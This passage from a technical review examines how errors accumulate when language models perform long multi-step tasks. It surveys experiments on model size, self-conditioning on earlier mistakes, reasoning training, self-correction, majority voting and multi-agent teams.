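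| Type of text | Exponent, older families (Llama 2, Pythia) | Exponent, newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) | Growth needed to halve the gap, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and stories | about 0 | about 0.13 | about 200 times |
| Programming solutions | about 0.2 | about 0.35 | about 7 times |

On ordinary prose, larger models drifted almost as much as small ones, even though their loss was lower. This is direct evidence against inferring from the scaling laws that error accumulation fades with size. On code, however, the gap shrank at a useful rate as models grew.

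To explain this, Cao and colleagues propose a simplified theory in which a model goes off course when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. More training data makes any particular word less rare, but it also brings in new rare words. If word frequency falls slowly with rank, as in ordinary prose, the chance of generating a rare word hardly drops as the data grows. In code, word frequency falls faster, and the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.33, close to the measured one. The match is encouraging but covers only three collections of text.

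Majumdar gives a different reason to expect code to fare better. If each token depends mainly on nearby tokens, as Majumdar assumes for code, the accumulated error stays below a fixed limit. This limit doesn't apply to free-form writing, where tokens depend on distant text.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. These were also mostly base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and their text came from plain sampling, which few products use. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, or a sampler that favours probable tokens, reduces the entropy enough to produce long, coherent text. In some of the largest tuned models, the entropy fell below the level that would match their loss. Both remedies raised the models' loss on human text, so a model can become more stable on its own output while its loss gets worse.

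## Experiments that vary model size on long tasks

Loss on human text only roughly predicts how a model handles its own output. A more direct test is to give models of several sizes the same long task and count their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues did this in September 2025 with the running sum described earlier. Larger models went longer before their first mistake. But when the transcript already contained mistakes, accuracy dropped at every size, except in models trained to think before answering.

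### Turns before the first mistake

The experiment compared four Qwen3 models (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with three Gemma3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion). On each turn, the model had to give the new total without first writing out any working. Each model did 100 runs.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake then fell quickly. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, that share dropped below 50% within 15 turns. The horizon formula puts the average error rate in that case at 4.5% or more per turn.

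In both families the larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, because they had at most four sizes from any family.

The prompt supplied both the plan and the facts, so the larger models' advantage probably did not come from knowing more, as it often does. The team suggests that a larger network may contain several circuits for the same calculation, so that their errors partly cancel out. Imitating this by taking a majority vote among many answers from one model helped only a little.

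The first turn is also easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the first answer is just the number next to the word. The team therefore tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Most of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of a total while doing something else.

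*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured how quickly one type of error falls with model size. Qwen3 models, again without thinking, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had seen, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the repeat instead. The table gives the error rate for flagging repeats after step 173, in runs with no earlier error of that type.

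| Parameters | Error rate per step | Runs with no such error after step 173 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.3% | 0 of 20 |
| 14 billion | 0.16% | 14 of 20 |
| 32 billion | 0.046% | 18 of 20 |

The error rate fell 28-fold as model size grew fourfold, from 8 to 32 billion parameters. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 2.4, compared with 0.34 for the parameter term of the loss. The largest model's error rate is based on only two errors, but even if the true rate were at the top of its confidence range, the exponent would be about 1.6. So on some skills, step errors can fall much faster with size than the loss does.

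Other errors did not follow this pattern. In a separate set of ten runs per size, the median first failure came at about step 32 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 148 for the 8-billion, 173 for the 14-billion and 101 for the 32-billion. In the main runs, the largest model tended to fail either very early or not at all, with 5 of its 20 runs failing within 25 steps and 6 never failing. A model's horizon depends on its weakest skill among those the task needs, so a large improvement in another skill may not lengthen it.

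### Planting mistakes in the transcript

These horizons end at the first mistake, so self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, cannot have shortened them. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sum went on, even with carried-over errors excluded. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations, the growing length of the transcript and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it.

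To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, past errors also contribute to the decline.

Both explanations were right, but size helped with only one of them. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 rose steadily with model size and was close to perfect in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters. Errors in the history lowered accuracy in every model, including these three, and a larger share of errors lowered it further.

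The team's main conclusion is that size does not reduce self-conditioning, but in one chart caption they state that size increases it. The stronger claim depends partly on how one measures the effect. Suppose a small model scores 60% with a clean history and 40% with a faulty one, while a large model scores 98% and 70%. The large model is more sensitive to its own mistakes, since its score drops by 28 points rather than 20, but a user would still prefer it because it is more accurate in both cases.

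The proposed explanation is that self-conditioning has the same source as in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they see. If the pattern is a series of wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total.

The multiplication experiment described earlier fits this explanation. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that correct earlier digits helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 less than they helped the 13-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's confidence in the last digit rose only from 0.11 to 0.25, though these are averages over only ten problems.

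On other tasks, wrong answers in the context can mislead models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five. Models often repeated the earlier wrong answer, sometimes on problems they could reliably solve from a clean start. The running sum differs because each turn has a new answer, so copying the last one would rarely make sense.

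One experiment on writing code suggests that larger models may be less affected by their own earlier errors. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared how well small code models did on a new attempt when they saw their failed program and when they started afresh. Seeing the failed program hurt the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but made no difference at 7 billion. Showing models solved examples from other tasks did no harm, so the extra length of the prompt was not the problem.

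This doesn't necessarily conflict with the running-sum result. A failed program may be mostly right, so a model that can find the fault can reuse the rest, but a list of wrong totals contains nothing worth reusing. The three models also span a narrow range of sizes, and all are much smaller than those in which Sinha and colleagues still found self-conditioning.

Carry-over is easier to demonstrate. In one of Serval's experiments, after the 8-billion-parameter model had counted correctly for about 100 records, Serval raised the count in the model's last answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. The instructions had told it to keep a running count, so it was following them correctly from a wrong starting number. Serval did not repeat this test on models of other sizes.

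### What thinking changed

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before each answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect disappeared. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever the text suggests. Thinking mode also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make the model treat each turn more independently. The team read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. If that explains the result, the models were ignoring their mistakes rather than recognizing them, and the same approach might not work on tasks where the model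 needs information from its earlier answers.

Asking a model to reason step by step was not enough to stop self-conditioning. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when the team gave them histories with artificial reasoning in every turn. Such histories are hard to build fairly, because each wrong total needs reasoning that leads to it, and the team had to choose where to put the error in that reasoning.

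Removing old turns from the transcript also helped models that answered without reasoning first. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but it would not work for a task that depends on something said 80 turns earlier.

Neither remedy requires a larger model, so a developer could greatly reduce self-conditioning from one model to the next without changing the number of parameters. Someone comparing the two might then wrongly attribute the improvement to scale.

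### Thousands of steps in one answer

The team also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while still giving the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not handle more than six.

The results were far better with thinking. The last column gives the constant error rate per step that would produce each result.

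| Model, September 2025 | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The figures are approximate because the team ran only 20 to 50 trials on the most expensive models. Developers have since released more capable ones. The figures also don't show how much of the gap between GPT-5 and the others is due to size, because the models differ in training and in how long they reason.

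DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison because DeepSeek-R1 is the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3. R1 managed more than 100 steps, while V3 failed at four. Training the model to think therefore increased the number of steps more than 25-fold without enlarging the network. But when the team gave Qwen3 and Gemma3 models ten words per turn and let them reason in writing, the larger ones again lasted for more turns.

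In principle, a network could learn to add a long list of numbers in parallel rather than one by one. The team therefore repeated the single-turn test with a chain of 2×2 matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models again did much better with it.

### Agents, and the limits of the running sum

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of AI agents, which other researchers had already annotated. They looked for runs in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until it failed, and estimate that these make up about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). In one WebShop failure, the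 agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

The annotated runs are weak evidence of self-conditioning. An agent may repeat a mistake because it saw itself make it, or because it never knew how to do that step. Telling these apart requires a comparison with an error-free history, which the annotated runs don't provide. The team acknowledges that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective, and gives this as a reason for using a simple artificial task.

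As they also say, success on the running sum is necessary but not sufficient for long work, because real tasks have many possible actions and may have several correct plans. Their measure of a flawless run gives no credit for corrected mistakes, so it understates what a model can do when mistakes are easy to undo. They describe the results as observations about current models, which further training might change, not as limits of the transformer design.

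A mistake can also have effects outside the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted-history experiments had no outside environment. If an agent deletes the wrong file, editing the transcript doesn't restore it.

### Longer procedures

Errors seem to accumulate in a similar way on a wider set of tasks. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on six procedures that have one correct result at each step. In one, the model receives a list of cities, each with a single onward connection, and must write out the route from one city to another. Others include turning a web page into a table and searching systematically for a valid travel plan. The prompts explain the procedure, so the main difficulty is carrying it out at length. The tasks had three difficulty levels, with outputs of up to about 500,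 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 72.9 | 58.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.8 | 23.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 68.4 | 50.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 68.7 | 46.4 | 19.5 |

The scores are averages out of 100. Larger models did much better at every length, and they kept a larger share of their short-task score on the longest tasks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama kept about a third of its score, while the 8-billion one kept less than a fifth. But the 72-billion Qwen model was hardly better than the 32-billion one. The mix of tasks changes slightly between lengths, so the columns are not perfectly comparable.

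Ye and colleagues checked whether the decline matched a constant error rate per entry, and in most cases accuracy fell faster. GPT-4o, for example, got 77% of the medium-length routes right. The long routes needed about 2.9 times as many tokens, so a constant error rate would give about 47%, but GPT-4o got 34%. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which roughly followed the constant-rate prediction on two of the tasks.

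Self-conditioning is not needed to explain the faster decline. In a separate test, the team divided the correct output into four parts and gave the model all the correct text before the part it had to write. Models still did worse on the later parts. Because that text contained no mistakes, the difficulty must have come from its length or from the later steps themselves. For the routes, the list of connections also grew, from about 4,800 tokens to 12,000. This agrees with Zhao's finding that longer inputs make the same steps less reliable.

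Reasoning training again made a large difference at a fixed size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 1% of the medium-length routes right, while a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. But similar training lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the medium-length travel plans from 95% to 54%, mainly because the model often reached its 16,000-token limit before giving an answer.

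### The dispute over puzzles

The argument about whether such failures are permanent began with much weaker models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

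Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, and that early mistakes compounded in later steps. They suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such complex problems.

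GPT-3's failure on larger problems is good evidence that it had not learned a general method. It is much weaker evidence on whether errors would still compound in a better model. The experiment varied the size of the problem, not the size of otherwise similar models. None of these models had the reasoning training that later raised the number of additions in a single answer from a handful to hundreds or thousands.

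The dispute resumed in June 2025 over reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary models did, but their accuracy also fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit.

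Part of this collapse occurs because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a low, constant error rate soon makes nearly every attempt fail. The table uses an assumed error rate of 0.1% per move.

| Disks | Minimum moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. River-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, but were still scored as failures. Long Hanoi solutions could also exceed the output limit, since at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens allow only 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models got it right almost every time, though Lawsen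 had the budget for only a few trials.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct for the cases it covers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well below the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. Stopping early can't explain wrong moves near the start. With 12 disks, Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves, or about 500 tokens, although with 10 disks it had made more than 100 correct moves.

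Writing a program also tests only whether a model knows the method, because the computer then carries out the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving models the method in the prompt did not help, and that they failed at about the same point. Both results support Sinha and colleagues' view that the models knew what to do but failed to carry it out. For practical work, the program may be the better answer anyway, because it avoids thousands of steps at which the model could make a mistake.

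### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Larger models may also fail in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistake each time or a different one. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers B has only bias, while a model that switches between A, B, C and D has a lot of variance. A model's incoherence here means the share of its total error that comes from variance.

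Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so a rise in it does not mean that mistakes are spreading more. Suppose a small model has squared bias of 0.30 and variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though bias and variance both fall and total error drops from 0.50 to 0.20.

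All the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when the team split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was much more incoherent but about as accurate. Its mistakes were more varied but not noticeably more frequent. The same pattern appeared when agents fixing software took more actions than usual on a given task.

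For studying scaling, the team's most useful experiment measured both loss and long-run behaviour in the same models. They trained small transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. In training, the models predicted each step from a position the program had reached, but in testing they had to continue from wherever their own steps had taken them.

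The loss fell with size along a clear power law, and larger models also got closer to the lowest point on their own runs. At least in this simple setting, then, lower loss did lead to better long runs. But bias (the consistent error) fell much faster than variance (the scatter between runs), which suggests that the larger models learned where to go more quickly than they learned to get there steadily.

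### Which effects shrink with size

The table lists the experiments that compared models of different sizes, grouped by the form of error propagation they measured. "Accumulation" here includes any rise in the error rate caused by the length of the task.

| Experiment | Accumulation | Carry-over | Self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running sum | Shrinks | Not measured | Does not shrink, but thinking removes it |
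| Serval, 400 records | Shrinks for flagging repeats, but not for all errors | Present at 8 billion parameters, other sizes not tested | Not measured |
| *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, programs | Not measured | Not measured | Shrinks between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
| Ye and colleagues, six procedures | Shrinks, but unevenly | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Hägele and colleagues, imitating a program | Total error shrinks, scatter more slowly | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |

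This section omits the puzzle studies because neither compared otherwise similar models of different sizes. The largest gap in the evidence is on carry-over, which is whether a model continues from an earlier wrong result. Filling that gap would require giving models of several sizes the same wrong intermediate result and counting how many continue from it.

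## Noticing and undoing mistakes

A mistake in a running sum makes the final total wrong only if it is not corrected before the end. LeCun's formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but people who do long jobs make many mistakes and fix most of them by rereading a draft, running a program or asking a colleague. A model that could recover as well as people do (notice a mistake and undo its effect before the task ends) could finish long tasks even with a fairly high error rate per step. Whether that makes scaling laws a reason for optimism depends on whether recovery comes from size, training or the software around the model.

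### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose the work is always in one of two states, correct or wrong. At each step, correct work goes wrong with probability a, and the model repairs wrong work with probability r. If the work starts out correct, then

P(correct after n steps) = r/(a + r) + [a/(a + r)] × (1 − a − r)^n

This is LeCun's formula when r is zero, meaning no mistakes are repaired. For any r above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, and the success rate levels off at r/(a + r). The table uses a = 1%.

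| Steps | No repair | 2% chance of repair per step | 20% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 68% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 67% | 95% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 67% | 95% |

If each step has a 20% chance of repairing a mistake, a mistake lasts five steps on average, and the work is wrong about 5% of the time. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate raises the long-run success rate from 95.2% to 97.6%.

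Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If these make up 5% of all mistakes, the last column falls to about 75% at 500 steps and 9% at 5,000. The decay is exponential again, but its speed now depends on the rate of irreversible mistakes.

In the May 2026 post that gave LeCun's decay as a half-life, Miranda proposed this two-state model for systems in which a checker accepts or rejects the language model's work and the language model can try again. Miranda suggested plotting success against length to see whether (1 − e)^n, the two-state model or a flat line fits best, but reported no measurements. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a flattening curve, as Zhao's work on hazard rates shows, so a good fit to the two-state model would not prove that the language model had repaired anything. Researchers would also have to search the runs for mistakes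 that the language model later undid.

A check can also stop a mistake before it enters the work. If a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and the model redoes them, a step error rate of 1% drops to about 0.1%, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to nearly 690, although the model itself is no more accurate. Getting the same tenfold gain from size alone would take about 900 times as many parameters, even if step errors fell as fast as the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

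This assumes that false alarms do no harm, which is true if they only make the model repeat a correct step. A checker that rewrites steps itself is riskier. If it fixes 90% of wrong steps but spoils 1% of right ones, it raises a step error rate of 1% to about 1.1%. The more accurate the model already is, the fewer right steps the checker can spoil before it does more harm than good.

### Checks from outside the model

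The most dependable checkers are ordinary programs. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, comes with a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whatever the size of the model that wrote it. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) describes this program as a hand-built function that evaluates the whole proof at once, so it does not have the weakness of a model that commits to one token at a time.

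The number of steps a model needs to produce a correct proof depends heavily on how often a checker reviews its work. If the checker can judge only the finished proof, a model with a 1% step error rate needs about 150 attempts on average to complete a 500-step proof, or some 76,000 steps. If the checker can approve the proof in ten pieces of 50 steps, each attempt at a piece succeeds 61% of the time, and the whole proof takes about 830 steps on average.

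Outside checkers cover only what someone has specified. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case, and a proof can pass Lean's check even if the theorem is not the one the user had in mind. Many long jobs, such as writing a report or planning a project, have no such checker.

In the same draft post, Miranda suggests why language models work in practice despite LeCun's argument. On this hypothesis, the leading developers lowered the error rate with more and better data, more computing power and heavy training after the initial stage, until the horizon exceeded what most users need. The evidence is circumstantial: in 2022 a person had to supervise almost every step, and by 2026 long runs by agents were routine. Over the same years developers also gave models tests to run and tools to inspect their work, so some of the improvement may have come from better recovery rather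 than fewer mistakes. Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not separate the effect of size from that of data and training.

### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

Where no outside checker exists, the obvious substitute is to ask the model to review its own answer. For years, this worked poorly with ordinary models. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that, without outside feedback, models could seldom correct their own reasoning and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. It proposes having the model review the work in a fresh session, where the text no longer appears as the model's own.

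Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether authorship matters. Tsui took a wrong statement, such as "the answer to 1 + 1 is 3", and put it either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Everything else stayed the same. If a model corrects the mistake when it seems to be the user's, it clearly has the knowledge to do so. Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the mistake is the model's) / (success rate when it is the user's)

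Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on tests ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's recovery rate drops when the mistakes are its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

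The blind spot was about as large in big models as in small ones. A larger model could still correct more of its own mistakes, because the blind spot is a ratio. If a larger model recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes and a smaller one from 40%, and both have a blind spot of 65%, the larger one corrects twice as many of its own.

Training had a much larger effect. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training a model further on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes shrank the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, without any training, shrank it by 89%.

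These remedies would work less well in use than they did in the experiment. Tsui had planted the mistakes, so he knew where to put "Wait". A user would not know, and Tsui did not measure how many right answers the same prompt would turn into wrong ones. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made by themselves as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Catching 10.8% of mistakes lengthens the horizon by about 12%, so a fresh session alone would not keep a long task from failing.

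Developers can also train a model to go back and redo part of its answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* divides an answer into segments and measures the model's uncertainty about the next token throughout each one. If a segment is unusually uncertain compared with other attempts at the same problem, the method erases it and the model rewrites it from the same starting point. Each retry raises the threshold for erasing, so the process cannot go on forever. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models this way and compared them with the same models trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores over 32 attempts on the AIME, a mathematics competition.

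| Training | 4 billion parameters, 2025 | 8 billion, 2025 | 4 billion, 2026 | 8 billion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.9% | 21.5% | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| GRPO | 37.5% | 39.9% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with erasing | 43.3% | 44.8% | 48.5% | 51.3% |

Erasing added about 5 to 6 points to GRPO's scores at both sizes, while doubling the parameter count never added more than 3. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and final scores don't measure how many real mistakes the model undid. The method also responds to uncertainty rather than error, so it would leave confident mistakes in place.

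### A million steps without a mistake

The longest flawless run came from MAKER, an elaborate system that used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), MAKER correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Reasoning models had failed on the same puzzle with far fewer disks in the tests by Shojaee and colleagues.

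MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the team had noticed that these were more often wrong. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer to the next call.

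If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]^k)

The next table gives the smallest lead needed to complete all the moves of the 20-disk puzzle at least 90% of the time, calculated with this formula.

| Error rate per reply | Lead needed | Average replies per move |
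|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | about 10 |
| 1% | 4 | about 4 |
| 0.1% | 3 | about 3 |
| 0.01% | 2 | about 2 |

Without voting, even the model in the last row would have practically no chance of solving the puzzle. With voting, making the model a thousand times more accurate only reduces the computation needed to a fifth. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At an error rate of 1%, a puzzle ten times longer raises it by only half a vote on average. Under these conditions, long tasks are possible without better step accuracy, which only reduces the computation they need.

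Splitting the task makes voting practical. If one reply had to contain 500 moves, a model with a 1% error rate per move would get all of them right in 0.7% of replies, and the system would have to collect hundreds of replies before the right sequence led the vote. Splitting also keeps the prompt short, which probably helps explain why adding disks barely changed the error rate per move.

Model size seems to have mattered little. When Meyerson and colleagues compared models on single moves, some small models without reasoning training made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. They chose gpt-4.1-mini largely because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models.

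The puzzle suits this approach unusually well because the prompt supplied the strategy, each move needed only a short description of the current position, and two replies could be compared character by character. The team distinguishes carrying out a plan from coming up with one, and MAKER does only the first. In early experiments, a version that also works out how to split up the problem did well at multiplying large numbers. The team acknowledges that it is still unclear whether most valuable work can be cut into such small pieces.

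### Why voting cannot remove shared mistakes

Voting works because different samples usually go wrong in different places. If they all make the same mistake, voting selects it. Suppose each sample is wrong on 10% of steps. In one case, all the mistakes are independent. In the other, every sample gets the same 2% of steps wrong, and only the remaining mistakes are independent.

| Samples in the majority vote | Wrong steps if all mistakes are independent | Wrong steps if some are shared |
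|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

In the second case, no number of votes brings the error rate below 2%, and the 50% horizon can never exceed 34 steps.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* draws the same distinction. A model that lacks a fact will get it wrong in every sample, while a slip in reasoning varies from one sample to the next. The paper suggests that with m independent samples the error rate e falls to e^m. That is the chance that *all* the samples are wrong, so it applies when a perfect checker picks out a correct one. For three samples and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.1%, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote. The paper also offers no way to tell in advance which kind of mistake a task will produce.

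In MAKER, separate samples sometimes made mistakes on the same move. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong both times. But at roughly one mistake per thousand moves, each run would contain only about ten mistakes, so this result rules out heavy overlap but not slight overlap. In the full puzzle, when the team counted overlong and badly formatted replies as votes, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be if mistakes were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of the overlap. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, and the team could not identify why. If the model had given a particular wrong move more often than the right one at even one position out of a million, adding votes would have made failure more likely.

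Voting could be less useful for larger models if their remaining mistakes are more consistent because, in Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting removes variance but not bias. They found that larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest.

Taking votes from different models does not fully solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models and questions with four options, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 open models and questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

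More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even across companies and designs. The paper's summary reports this for "larger and more accurate models", but the number of parameters had almost no effect of its own. In the statistical analysis of the 349 open models, a typical difference in accuracy went with 1.3 to 1.4 points more agreement, and a typical difference in size with only about 0.1. Larger models are usually more accurate, though, so in practice their mistakes will tend to be more alike. This may be partly because the questions good models still miss have one especially plausible wrong option. If so, the trend is partly due to which questions remain, rather than to the models becoming more similar.

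A model is also worse at checking another model's work when the two make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. Such a reviewer may catch most mistakes but still pass the ones that voting also misses.

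### Mistakes that pass between agents

Many systems now divide a job among several agents, which creates a new way for the job to go wrong. If four agents each do one part and each fails 5% of the time, at least one part is wrong in 18.5% of cases. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that with n independent parts and no checking, the team's failure rate is at most n times that of a single agent. If a coordinator catches a share d of the mistakes, the same reasoning lowers the limit to n(1 − d) times the single agent's rate. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the mistakes would therefore return the team of four to a failure rate of about 5%.

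The best-known measurements come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave every arrangement the same total token budget. The last column of the table follows from the success rates.

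| Arrangement | Average success rate | Reported error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, outputs simply joined | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean seventeen times as many failures. The main experiments used at most four agents, so a ratio of failure rates that high would exceed the limit of n. For failed tasks, the paper gives a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification no longer had a significant effect on success once the analysis allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

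The poor result for separate agents is also not evidence against voting, because nobody compared their outputs or took a vote. The coordinator did reduce some kinds of mistakes. Agents lost track of something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when they worked alone, compared with 8.3% under a coordinator.

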